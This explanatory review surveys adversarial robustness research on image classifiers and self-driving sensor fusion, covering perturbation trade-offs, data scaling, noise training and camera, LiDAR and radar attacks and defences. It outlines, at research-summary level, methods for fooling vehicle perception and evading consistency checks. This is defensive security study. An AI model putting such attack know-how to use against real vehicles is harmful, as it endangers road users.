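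Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, used simple synthetic data, adapted from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues, in which robustness involves an unavoidable trade-off. Suppose each example has one strong clue, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak clues, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus random noise of standard deviation 1. A weak clue is nearly useless alone, but the sign of their sum matches the label 99.9% of the time.

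An attacker who may change every value by 0.06 can make all the weak clues favour the wrong class, so that the sum is almost always wrong, but can barely change the strong clue. A classifier that uses only the strong clue keeps its 95% accuracy under attack, but its accuracy on unaltered inputs is almost 5 points lower than it could be. This example shows how such a loss can arise, but not how large it must be for real images, which are far more complicated.

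### Protection against one kind of change

The same data show why resistance to one kind of attack may not carry over to another. Suppose the attacker can now change the values by a total of 2, divided among them in any way. Applying the whole change to the strong clue turns +1 into −1 and fools the classifier that relies on it. The classifier that adds up the weak clues is barely affected, because its sum is typically around 300 and moves by at most 2. Each classifier therefore withstands the attack that defeats the other, and Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier for these data can do better than guessing on average across the two attacks.

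They proved a similar, slightly weaker result for small rotations and shifts of an image. A classifier can ignore the places where a shift might move the strong clue, but it must then rely on the weak clues, which an attacker can reverse with small changes to every value.

In their experiments on real pictures, the conflict was milder. They attacked each training image in several ways, then trained either on the version that raised the loss most or on all the versions. The resulting networks resisted several kinds of change, but their error was usually 5 to 10 points higher than that of a network trained against a single kind. An attacker could also combine methods, for example a smaller rotation with smaller pixel changes, and some combinations did more harm than either method at full strength.

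Results were worse on handwritten digits, which are usually the easy case. A network trained against changes limited in three different ways seemed robust to all three, but attacks that used no gradients reduced its accuracy to 52%. It had learned to mask its gradients during adversarial training. Tramèr and Boneh found that training against per-pixel changes alone can also mask the gradients that other attacks need. Their finding casts doubt on an early sign that robustness to one kind of change transfers to another. Mądry and colleagues had seen that sign in their digit network, which resisted changes limited by straight-line distance.

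The conflict may be larger than measured. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), which also covers training against several kinds of change, notes that Tramèr and Boneh do not mention running their attacks from several random starts. Doing so might lower their models' accuracy further. A later comparison by Scionis and colleagues also suggests poor transfer, since the leading model for per-pixel changes did poorly by other measures.

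However, attacks that limit the total change can overlap with attacks that limit the change to each value. Under a limit on the total, an attacker can change a few values a lot or many values slightly. With a total budget of 4, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the attacker could turn four values from black to white or move about 128 values by 8/255 each. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limited the change to each value as well as the total. On ordinary networks, attacks limited to 32/255 per value typically kept 97% of their success. Results varied more on adversarially trained networks, so a developer can't assume that protection against one kind of attack covers the other.

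### Robust models and human categories

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks that ignore tiny changes also sort pictures more as people do, using four adversarially trained ImageNet models. They searched for pictures that two models confidently placed in different categories, such as lion and race car. The search used an image generator, so the 1,008 resulting pictures contained object-like shapes instead of meaningless noise. Sixty people then chose between the two categories, with ten judging each picture.

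The models' choices matched individual people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. The majority view of the other participants matched those answers at least 85% of the time. The design explains some of this contrast. The two models always disagreed, so each answer matched exactly one of them, and the average for the four models had to be about 50%. One model could still have matched people much more often than the others, but none did.

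A fairer comparison used 17 other robust models that had not been used to make the pictures. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between a model's robust accuracy and its agreement with people.

These results are consistent with the models' robust accuracy, because the training objective covers only small changes to natural images and the generated pictures were not limited to such changes. The study included no ordinarily trained models, so it can't show whether adversarial training brought the networks closer to human judgement. Earlier work on smaller pictures suggests that adversarial training can do this, because when a robust and an ordinary model disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust one.

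## Does training on varied images help?

Adding a large and varied collection of ordinary images to adversarial training makes a network more robust. Ordinary training takes less computation because it includes no attacks, but when Carmon and colleagues added half a million images to it, the network's robust accuracy was still 0%.

A white-box attack is only one of the things that variety might protect against. The evidence covers three:

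- natural distribution shift, such as fog, or a painting of a dog when the training pictures were photographs
- visible black-box manipulation, such as a pattern laid over the picture
- white-box attack within a small perturbation budget

Researchers use the word "robustness" for all of these, but variety has very different effects on them.

### The same networks with more pictures

In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) compared networks of the same design that had learned from 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million pictures. They did this for ResNets and for vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and learn how to combine information from them. All the networks finished their training on the standard ImageNet set of 1.3 million pictures.

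The table gives average accuracy for the eight networks attacked. The corrupted pictures have added noise, blur, weather effects or similar damage. The artworks are paintings, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The attack is eight-step PGD with a budget of 1/255, which is one brightness step.

| Training pictures | Unaltered | Corrupted | Artworks | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
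| 1.3 million | 77.0% | 50.9% | 22.0% | 10.6% |
| 12.8 million | 83.6% | 63.8% | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| 300 million | 84.8% | 67.9% | 56.1% | 13.9% |

More data raised accuracy on artworks by 34 percentage points, but accuracy under attack by only 3. Bhojanapalli and colleagues concluded that larger training sets improve resistance to attack. Six of the eight networks did better under attack when trained on 300 million pictures than on 1.3 million, but the other two did worse. One vision transformer's accuracy under attack fell from 14.3% to 5.4%, although its accuracy on artworks more than doubled. No network at any data size classified more than 25% of the attacked pictures correctly, even though the attacks could change the pictures by only an eighth as much as is usual for CIFAR-10.

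### From 1.2 million pictures to 22 billion

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 published models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. They measured the attack success rate in six categories:

- random changes to hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- a semi-transparent pattern of circles over the picture
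- semi-transparent grids of nested polygons
- objects cut out and pasted onto a black or noisy background
- the noise, blur, weather and similar damage described above
- the artworks described above

The last two categories test natural shift. The other four are visible manipulations that require no knowledge of the model. None of the six involves searching for a change that would fool a particular model, so they are attacks in a looser sense than PGD.

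Averaged over the six categories, the success rate fell by about 3 points for every tenfold increase in data:

attack success rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training pictures).

For 1.2 million pictures, the logarithm is 6.08 and the formula gives a success rate of 36.3%. The rate falls to 33.2% for 12 million pictures and 22.9% for 22 billion. Multiplying the data by about 18,000 lowers the predicted rate by about 13 percentage points. A separate formula for model size gives the same reduction for a tenfold increase in parameters.

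Neither formula separates the two causes, because developers usually train larger models on larger data sets. The correlation between data size and model size was 0.59, so the data formula gives data some of the credit that belongs to size. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore also fitted both together:

attack success rate (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 × log₁₀(pictures) − 12.53 × log₁₀(parameters).

With this formula, ten times the data at a fixed model size gives a reduction of less than half a point, while ten times the parameters still gives a reduction of 12.5 points.

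The effect of size also appears when the data stays the same. The DINOv2 models all learned, without labels, from the same 142 million pictures. The success rate fell from 32.6% for the smallest model, with 23 million parameters, to 10.3% for the largest, with 1.1 billion, or about 13 points per tenfold increase in parameters. The larger models have wider layers as well as more of them, so this doesn't show what depth contributes.

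The figure for data is less certain. Zimmerli and colleagues compared two models of the same design and size, one trained on 400 million pictures and the other on 2.5 billion. The success rate was 27.1% for the first and 24.3% for the second. The drop is close to what the data-only formula predicts and several times larger than the joint formula predicts. The study gives no error bars for either rate.

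### The choice of pictures

Individual models were often far from the fitted line. Models listed as trained on 1.2 million pictures had success rates from 22% to 66%, while the data formula predicts 36%. Part of this spread may come from how training data was recorded, since Zimmerli and colleagues warn that developers don't document it in a standard way.

The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest success rate of all, about 20 points below the data formula's prediction. Its developers had selected its training pictures carefully. SigLIP2, a model of almost the same size, learned from 22 billion captioned pictures, about 155 times as many as DINOv2, and had a success rate of 15.6%. Zimmerli and colleagues take results like this as evidence that careful selection can matter more than quantity. The two models also learned by different methods, so selection may not be the only reason for the difference.

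DINOv2 did not lead in every category. Artworks fooled it 17.9% of the time and SigLIP2 only 4.0%. SigLIP2's training set of billions of web pictures probably includes many paintings and drawings, so it may have covered this kind of shift. Across the 36 models, artworks were also the category where more data helped most.

CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with their captions, mostly did worse than their training data would suggest. Attacks on one small CLIP model trained on 2 billion pictures succeeded 40% of the time, compared with a predicted 26%. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the poor quality of captioned pictures from the web is the reason. For a given number of pictures, attacks succeeded nearly 7 percentage points more often on models trained on web collections than on other models. But the CLIP models were tested without any training on ImageNet's labels, which may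 explain part of the gap.

Filtering the training data can also create weaknesses. One CLIP model trained on strictly filtered data resisted colour changes well but had unusual trouble with heavy masks, possibly because the filter had removed pictures of partly hidden objects.

### New shapes, but not new colours

Zimmerli and colleagues also tried adding manipulated pictures to the training set. They took three copies of an ordinary 50-layer ResNet and trained them further on pictures, half of which had a polygon mask over them. The masks were fixed or random patterns, so this was not adversarial training.

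The copies were also more resistant to masks they had not seen in training. Grids of five-sided and twenty-sided polygons fooled the original network on 39% and 47% of pictures, but fooled each of the three copies on less than 16%. The copies were also more resistant to rotated masks and to masks twice as opaque.

The training carried over poorly to new colours. All three copies did worse on a colour scheme missing from their training, although the drop was smaller for the two trained on two schemes than for the one trained on a single scheme. The copy trained on the most varied masks did best when shape, layout and colour were all new. Varying the training masks therefore helped, but mostly with the features that were varied. The copies' accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures was 75% to 77%, compared with 80% for the original network.

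In a comparison with people, six participants each classified 25 pictures at every strength of one of the most effective masks, choosing from ten classes.

| Classifier | No mask | Light mask | Medium mask | Heavy mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| ResNet trained on one mask pattern | 99.9% | 99.1% | 97.4% | 87.2% |
| DINOv2, second-smallest | 100% | 99.3% | 95.8% | 86.5% |
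| CLIP, small | 99.3% | 96.3% | 87.4% | 69.1% |
| Ordinary ResNet | 99.9% | 89.3% | 52.1% | 26.2% |

Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that people consistently outperformed all the models. Their figures support this only for the heavy mask. Under the light mask, people made four mistakes in 150 answers, and the two best models had a slightly lower error rate.

### Small optimised changes

The 36-model study included no gradient-based attacks, which Zimmerli and colleagues list as a limitation. Other researchers have run such attacks on the same families of models.

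Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, attacked DINOv2 with 30 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255. The largest model's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 85.2% to 0.3%. The same model had the lowest success rate of the 36 against visible manipulation and natural shift.

Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification*, ran both kinds of test on the smallest DINOv2 model, using a different collection of photographs. The model classified 94.9% of the unaltered pictures correctly, 94.5% after blurring, 94.6% after JPEG compression and 94.4% after conversion to greyscale. Under PGD with a budget of 3/255, it classified none correctly.

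CLIP does no better. In *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an ordinary CLIP model against a ten-step attack with a budget of only 1/255. The attack cut the model's accuracy on ImageNet from 59.7% to 1.2%, and its average accuracy over ten data sets from 59.6% to 2.3%.

An attacker can also find such changes without access to the model's internals. In *CLIPure* (2025), an attack that used only the model's outputs reduced ordinary CLIP's average accuracy over 13 data sets to 3.6%, at a budget of 8/255. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found CLIP more vulnerable than standard models to black-box and transferred attacks on CIFAR-10. Training on captions also makes CLIP vulnerable to written words placed in a picture, which can mislead it about what the picture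 shows.

There is at least one partial exception. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated pictures built on several of these models. Even white-box PGD never succeeded more than 62% of the time against the detectors built on DINOv2, which the study attributes to how DINOv2 learned. But this result comes from a different task, and the results of Pulfer and colleagues show that it doesn't hold for DINOv2 in general. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reviews earlier work which found that learning without labels made models more robust to corrupted pictures, but gave DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, no extra security against adversarial inputs.

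Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested whether more data would solve the problem, using an artificial visual task for which they could approximate an unlimited supply of training examples. With this much data, the network's ordinary errors were mostly close to the true boundary between classes, where people also found the examples hard. But adversarial errors still occurred almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes.

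Adversarial errors fell by 90% when Kindermans and Staats limited the attacker to examples that could have come from the task itself. Most of the harmful changes therefore produced inputs that the task never generates, so training on more examples from the task would not cover them. Adding random noise to the training examples, which takes them outside the usual range, similarly reduced adversarial errors.

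### Data augmentation and noise

Adding noise is a form of data augmentation, in which developers alter training pictures in ways that shouldn't change the label. Common alterations include flipping, shifting and cropping. This adds variety without new photographs, and each alteration trains the network to ignore one kind of change.

Noise has a closer connection with attacks than the other alterations do. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, explain the connection with a linear classifier. Suppose it mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 picture, when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary between classes affects the label. That part is a single number from a bell curve, again with standard deviation 0.1.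 If it crosses the boundary 1% of the time, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations away, so the nearest error is at a distance of

2.33 × 0.1 ≈ 0.23.

A typical noisy copy is √3,072 × 0.1 ≈ 5.5 from the original. An error rate of 1% in heavy noise therefore implies an adversarial input about 24 times closer to the original.

Real networks are not linear, but Ford and colleagues found that for most test pictures the nearest error was roughly where this calculation predicts. We should therefore expect a network that makes some errors in noise to have adversarial inputs nearby, even if the boundary between its classes is not strange.

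A theorem supports part of this for every possible model. If a model mislabels 1% of the noisy copies, at least half of the copies are within 0.23 of an error. The usual limit on straight-line changes in CIFAR-10 attacks is 0.5. For half of the noisy copies to be at least that far from any error, the model's error rate in this noise must be below about 3 in 10 million. A tester who finds no errors in 10,000 noisy copies can't tell whether the model meets that standard. The theorem applies only to noisy copies, so the evidence for a link on the original pictures comes from the experiments.

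Training on noise helped, as expected, but only to a degree. An ImageNet network trained this way improved from 40% to 68% on noisy pictures. On CIFAR-10, noise training also made a network more resistant to small optimised changes, though adversarial training helped more.

The benefit did not extend to every kind of damage. The ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 60% to 54% on pictures with fog and from 45% to 39% on pictures with altered contrast. Even its resistance to noise was narrow. It correctly classified 57% of pictures with the heaviest noise, but only 10% when the same noisy pictures had been saved as JPEG files, which changes them in ways people can hardly see.

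Adversarial training has similar side effects. Ford and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that did better than an ordinary one on noisy and blurred images, but on the most severe contrast changes its accuracy was 55%, compared with 85% for the ordinary network. The digit network of Mądry and colleagues was an exception to the link between resisting small changes and doing better in noise, because it did only the first. With its brightness threshold, it did not behave like a linear model.

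Ford and colleagues suggested that resistance to attacks and to realistic corruption should improve together. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, found more conflict between the two among 55 ImageNet models. For a large convolutional network, the average score on ten sets of unattacked pictures, most of them with some natural or artificial shift, was 51.0% after ordinary training, 57.4% after training on a larger and more varied set, and 44.4% after adversarial training. Adversarial training protected networks against attacks but made them worse at handling most kinds of shift.

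### Typical changes and worst changes

An average success rate over many manipulations is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can choose among them. The average success rate against SigLIP2 was 15.6%, but the most opaque circle pattern fooled it on 65.9% of pictures. For the largest DINOv2 model, the figures were 10.3% and 26.6%. Zimmerli and colleagues also found that models from the same family tended to be most vulnerable to the same mask, so an attacker who knows only the family can choose an effective one.

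The difference between random and deliberately chosen changes is far greater when the changes are small. Suppose a developer trains the linear classifier described earlier on copies of its dog picture, altered by the same coin-toss changes of 8/255. The chance that a copy crosses the boundary is less than 1 in 10^180. Even billions of copies would almost certainly produce no errors for the classifier to learn from, yet an attacker who follows the gradient crosses the boundary in one step.

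Stronger noise would push more copies across the boundary, but for 1% of them to cross, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.39, more than a third of the range from black to white. Noise training therefore has to use heavy noise to have any effect on small attacks, and this can make the pictures hard to recognise. Adversarial training can keep its changes small because it uses the attacker's search method to find them.

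## Do several kinds of sensor make deception harder?

Varied training data can come from different sensors as well as different pictures. Many self-driving vehicles combine cameras with LiDAR and radar, a practice called sensor fusion. An attacker who fools the camera may still have to fool the other sensors, depending on how the system combines their data.

### What each sensor measures

Camera pictures show texture, lettering and lane markings in fine detail, but they don't measure distance directly, and they are poor in low light.

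LiDAR sends out pulses of infrared laser light and uses the reflections to produce a point cloud, a list of points in space with three coordinates each. The LiDAR used to record KITTI, a standard collection of driving scenes, has 64 lasers and completes a full circle about every 100 milliseconds. It measures distance precisely but leaves gaps between the points, so only a few points may fall on a distant car.

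Radar uses radio waves to measure an object's distance, direction and speed. It works well in fog and rain but shows much less detail than the other two.

Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, distinguish between early and late fusion. Other researchers add a mid-level type:

- **Early fusion** joins raw or lightly processed data before the main network receives them. For example, the system can work out which pixel each LiDAR point falls on and attach that pixel's colour to the point.
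- **Mid-level fusion** gives each sensor its own network branch, which turns the data into features, or numbers that describe patterns such as edges and shapes. Later layers merge the features.
- **Late fusion** keeps the sensors apart until near the output. In its simplest form, each branch produces its own list of objects, and the system compares the lists.

The boundaries vary between studies. Some researchers also use "late fusion" for networks that merge features shortly before the output.

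### When redundancy helps

Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of fooling the camera and an independent 30% chance of fooling the LiDAR. The attacker's overall chance of success depends on how the system combines the two results.

| What the attacker must do | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Fool both sensors | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% |
| Fool the camera, because the system relies on it alone | 30% |
| Fool either sensor | 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% |

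A second sensor can therefore cut the risk by more than two-thirds or raise it by more than half, and the same system can do both. If a car brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle, an attacker must fool both sensors to hide a pedestrian, but only one to make the car brake for nothing. Requiring both sensors to agree before braking reverses the two risks. With three sensors and a majority vote, the attacker must fool at least two for either attack, and succeeds 21.6% of the time.

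These figures also assume that the sensors fail independently. If the same object fools the LiDAR in 80% of the cases where it fools the camera, an attacker who must fool both succeeds 24% of the time instead of 9%. Independence is a better assumption for accidental faults than for attacks. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that extra sensors help against random attacks but not against an attacker who knows a particular sensor and targets it.

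Most fused networks add or multiply numbers from the different sensors rather than taking a vote, so one extreme value can outweigh the rest. Suppose three sensors each give the label "car" a score of +2, and the system reports a car if the average is positive. An attacker who pushes one score down to −10 lowers the average to −2, and the system doesn't report the car even though the other two sensors still detect it.

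### Evidence in favour of fusion

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, compared camera-only, LiDAR-only and fused versions of the same object detector, a network that draws boxes around objects and labels them. They measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as a detector finds more real objects and reports fewer false ones. On unaltered scenes from the self-driving car company Waymo, early fusion scored 0.361, late fusion 0.350, camera-only 0.322 and LiDAR-only 0.238.

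The fused detectors also did better under white-box attacks on one sensor's data. The early-fusion detector did much better than the camera-only detector when the attacker could change the whole image, and both fused detectors did far better than the LiDAR-only detector when the attacker changed the LiDAR data. Part of this advantage may come from the fused detectors' higher scores before the attack. The test set had only 202 scenes.

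Adversarial training, which usually helps image classifiers, worked badly here. When Wang and colleagues trained the early-fusion detector on attacked images, its score on unaltered scenes fell from 0.361 to 0.200. It also became less resistant to image attacks, except very strong ones, which defeated every version.

Training a detector on attacked data from one sensor usually made it less resistant to attacks on the other. Training on attacked images sharply reduced resistance to LiDAR attacks, and training on attacked LiDAR data reduced resistance to image attacks by less. Attacking both kinds of data during training avoided some of these problems, but it improved robustness only slightly, and some of the resulting detectors were still less robust than the originals.

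Wang and colleagues suspect that the training attacks were unrealistic. A detector that must withstand changes to every pixel can make overcautious predictions, such as a huge box around a small car. Training on attacks confined to the cars did less damage. Training also used a fast one-step attack, which may be partly to blame because this shortcut can fail badly in image classifiers.

### Attacks through one sensor

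In *Sensor Adversarial Traits* (2021), Park, Liu and colleagues attacked AVOD, a camera-LiDAR detector that was then among the most accurate with public code. Their white-box attack changed only the camera image. It hid 94% of the 10,920 vehicles they tried it on, although the LiDAR data still showed them. A similar attack to make AVOD report vehicles that weren't there succeeded 89% of the time.

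AVOD did use its LiDAR. Park and colleagues also paired camera images with LiDAR data across scenes, making 360,000 combinations, most of them mismatched. The detector still placed 91% of its possible boxes correctly according to the LiDAR data. A photograph of the wrong scene therefore had little effect, but small, carefully chosen changes to the right one hid nearly every vehicle. A developer who tested the detector only with mismatched or noisy images could easily conclude that the LiDAR protected it.

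They then tried several defences. Training on images with simulated fog, snow and other distortions lowered the hiding attack's success rate only from 94% to 92%. Adversarial training lowered it to 63%, but also reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs. A fusion layer designed to cope with noise in one sensor, together with a matching training method, lowered it to 80%. The same combination worked better against the attack that creates false vehicles, lowering its success rate from 89% to 39%.

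Park and colleagues argue that AVOD is a fairer test than the less accurate fused detector in an earlier paper by three of Wang's group. When Wang and colleagues tested AVOD, they found it very vulnerable through both sensors, and more so through LiDAR. They suggest that the form of the LiDAR data matters. AVOD receives LiDAR points as a map seen from above, which preserves every small displacement an attacker makes. Their own detectors received a depth image, and creating that image smooths away some of the displacements.

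Altering only the LiDAR data can also mislead a detector that combines LiDAR and camera input. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) added false points above a car in simulated LiDAR data and left the camera image unchanged. The detector missed the car in 39% of cases with 20 false points and in 99% with 200. Distant cars were easier to hide, probably because fewer real points represent them.

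Newer fusion designs have not solved the problem. Cheng, Choi and colleagues argue in *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) that a fused model is only as secure as its most vulnerable sensor. They tested six camera-LiDAR detectors with patterns that affected only the camera. A pattern on a target vehicle reduced the detectors' average confidence in it from 0.728 to 0.156, below the 0.3 needed to count as a detection. For a camera-only detector, confidence fell from 0.955 to 0.095, so adding LiDAR gave the target little protection.

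A pattern on the road, away from any vehicle, had more varied effects. It lowered one detector's mean average precision from 0.824 to 0.353 and another's from 0.886 to 0.553, but hardly affected the other four. The camera-only detector was also unaffected, so the difference can't be due to LiDAR. The two vulnerable detectors processed images with transformers, which relate distant parts of a picture to one another. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the transformer in one of them with a convolutional network, the parts of the image it was sensitive to became more concentrated on the objects.

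### One object, two sensors

A real object on the road can affect several sensors at once. Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, simulated an object on a car's roof and calculated how it would appear to the camera and the LiDAR. They optimised the shape and colours of a single object to work on any car in a data set. An attack succeeded if the detector missed the car or reported a false object.

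The table shows the success rates on KITTI and on XENITH, a larger collection of city driving scenes. The object always appeared in both sensors' data, but in some tests the researchers optimised it against only one sensor.

| Detector | Sensor targeted | KITTI | XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | LiDAR | 33.2% | 32.6% |
| Camera and LiDAR | None (random object) | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| Camera and LiDAR | LiDAR | 10.1% | 15.3% |
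| Camera and LiDAR | Camera | 28.4% | 49.6% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Both | 34.7% | 49.8% |

Adding a camera made the LiDAR input much harder to exploit, but it also gave the attacker another input to attack. The two effects roughly cancelled out on KITTI, while on XENITH the fused detector was easier to fool than the LiDAR-only one. Attacking both sensors was hardly more effective than attacking the camera alone, so the attacker didn't have to overcome each sensor separately.

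The fusion step also created errors. A pixel shows an object's direction but not its distance, so everything along the same line of sight appears at or near the same pixel. When the detector attached image features to LiDAR points, it could therefore attach misleading features from the rooftop object to points far behind it. The detector then reported vehicles far from the object.

Adversarial training was more successful here than it was for Wang and colleagues. Combined with extra layers that filter noise from the image features, it reduced the attack's overall success rate on XENITH from 49.8% to 10.8%, while average precision on unaltered scenes fell only from 84.6% to 84.0%. The rate of hidden cars fell from 43% to under 4%, but false detections fell only from 11.8% to 7.5%. Tu and colleagues trained the detector against the same type of rooftop object they tested it on, and warn that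 the protection may not extend to other attacks.

### Cameras and radar

Radar might seem a better sensor to combine with a camera because it works so differently. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five published camera-radar systems in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate the distance to each part of the scene.

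They disturbed one sensor at a time. The eight camera disturbances were three ordinary blurs, four motion blurs and the distortion caused by an extra lens. The three radar disturbances gave points the wrong distance, added false points or removed real ones. The table shows the effect of one motion blur and of each radar disturbance, all at the highest strength tested. It gives the change in mean average precision for the object detectors, where a fall is bad, and the change in average distance error for the other systems, where a rise is bad.

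| System | Vertical motion blur | Radar distances changed by 200% | 50% false radar points added | 70% of radar points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT (precision) | −25% | −4% | −2% | −3% |
| CRN (precision) | −25% | −8% | −7% | −3% |
| RC-PDA (error) | +175% | +21% | +2% | +4% |
| Cam&mmWave (error) | +412% | +13% | +2% | +3% |
| DORN (error) | +333% | +17% | +1% | +2% |

Camera disturbances did far more damage than radar disturbances. Even the weakest of the three vertical blurs more than tripled Cam&mmWave's error and lowered RADIANT's precision by 20%. Some of the radar effects may be due to chance, since the precision of both object detectors rose slightly when Zhou and colleagues added 10% false points.

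They attribute the imbalance to how the systems use radar. The object detectors generally find candidate objects in the camera image, then keep only the radar points that match one of them, so most false radar points never reach the final decision. But if blur prevents the camera branch from finding a pedestrian, the radar points that show the pedestrian may also be discarded. This is close to the middle row of the redundancy table, where the system depends on the camera alone.

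None of the disturbances involved a search for the change that would most harm a particular system. They are closer to bad weather or a damaged lens than to PGD, so the small radar effects don't show that these systems would resist a deliberate attack on their radar. After all, Yang, Ji and colleagues could hide almost any car from a fused detector by choosing false LiDAR points carefully. Zhou and colleagues also didn't test any camera-only systems, so their results can't show how much more harm the blur would have done without radar.

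### Checking the sensors against one another

Zhou and colleagues propose three repairs for future work, none of which they have tested. The system could estimate how reliable each sensor currently is, check whether the sensors agree, and switch to the more reliable sensor when one fails badly (failover).

One way to measure disagreement between a camera and a radar is

|camera distance − radar distance| / (camera uncertainty + radar uncertainty),

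leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the camera branch estimates that a car is 40 metres away, give or take 3, and the radar measures 25 metres, give or take 1, the disagreement is 15/4 = 3.75. That is a clear warning, although it doesn't show which sensor is wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing both with a prediction from the previous few moments. If the car was 26 metres away a fraction of a second ago, the camera is the likelier culprit.

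An attacker who knows this formula has an obvious target in the camera branch's uncertainty. Raising it to 20 metres would reduce the disagreement to 15/21, or about 0.7, which looks harmless. The system might then trust the camera less, which would limit the damage, but we would need to test an adaptive attack to find out how well these parts work together.

In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) ran such a test on a similar defence. Their detector takes a camera image, a LiDAR depth map, and a second depth map calculated from a pair of cameras. They added a small network that looks for an input inconsistent with the other two. It estimates the probability that each input is under attack and the probability that none is. The detector combines the inputs in four ways, one using all three and the others each leaving out a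 different one. If the small network gives a 95% probability that the camera image is under attack, the combination without that image supplies 95% of the result.

The attacker had full access to the detector, including the check, and could alter one input by up to 16/256 of its range. The table gives average precision for cars on KITTI, out of 100.

| How the detector combines inputs | No attack | Camera image attacked | LiDAR depth attacked | Two-camera depth attacked |
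|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the features | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Averages the features | 93.6 | 12.6 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Learned weights, trained on attacks | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Odd-one-out check, trained on attacks | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Attacked input left out from the start | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

Without protection, one attacked input ruined the result even though the other two were correct. Averaging was no better, as expected from the example with three scores. The odd-one-out check kept precision within about 5 points of a detector that never used the attacked input. Adding the check required training only about 3% of the detector's parameters on attacks.

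This is the best evidence that several sensors can make deception harder, but the attack took only ten steps, and longer searches have broken other defences that withstood short ones. The three inputs were also less independent than they seem, because two came from cameras. The digital attack could change the camera image without changing the depth map calculated from cameras. A pattern painted on a real car would probably alter both, and the LiDAR data would then conflict with the other two inputs.

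The check also needs inputs that carry much the same information. Yang, Lin and colleagues tried it on kitchen videos, using pictures, motion and sound as inputs. It correctly identified the attacked input between 73% and 89% of the time, compared with at least 93% for the driving scenes. It also raised a false alarm on about a third of unaltered videos. A cupboard can close silently, so a mismatch between picture and sound is weak evidence of an attack.

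### When the false data agree

A consistency check compares a measurement with other sources. *SoK* (2022), an earlier review of driving security, describes these sources as "ideally independent". An attacker can defeat the check by making the false data consistent.

An attacker can sometimes deceive a system that has several kinds of sensor by changing only one sensor's data. In a frustum attack, the attacker alters LiDAR data so that a vehicle seems nearer or farther away along the camera's line of sight. The vehicle still lines up with its place in the camera image, so a check that compares only those positions does not detect the attack. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (2025) proposes also comparing the relationships between objects. In its example, an attacker makes a van seem farther from the observing car, and the van's position relative to a truck no longer matches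 in the camera and LiDAR data. An attacker who knew about this check could look for a change that left such relationships intact.

In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) tested an attacker who controls both the camera and LiDAR data. They inserted matching images and LiDAR points of cars and pedestrians into 400 KITTI scenes. The detector reported the false object in 342 of them (85.5%). The success rate was 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians.

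The simulation assumed that the attacker had already deceived each sensor. The 85.5% is therefore the chance that the detector accepts matching false data, and doesn't account for the difficulty of producing that data. The false objects were also copies of real ones from other scenes, so the detector was doing what it was trained to do. A better detector might accept them even more often.

Producing such data on a road would be much harder than fooling one sensor, because the two false signals would have to match in position and arrive at almost the same moment while the target vehicle was moving. Khan and Hasan left physical tests for future work. A consistency check can be useful even if a capable attacker could beat it, because it stops attackers who can reach only one sensor.

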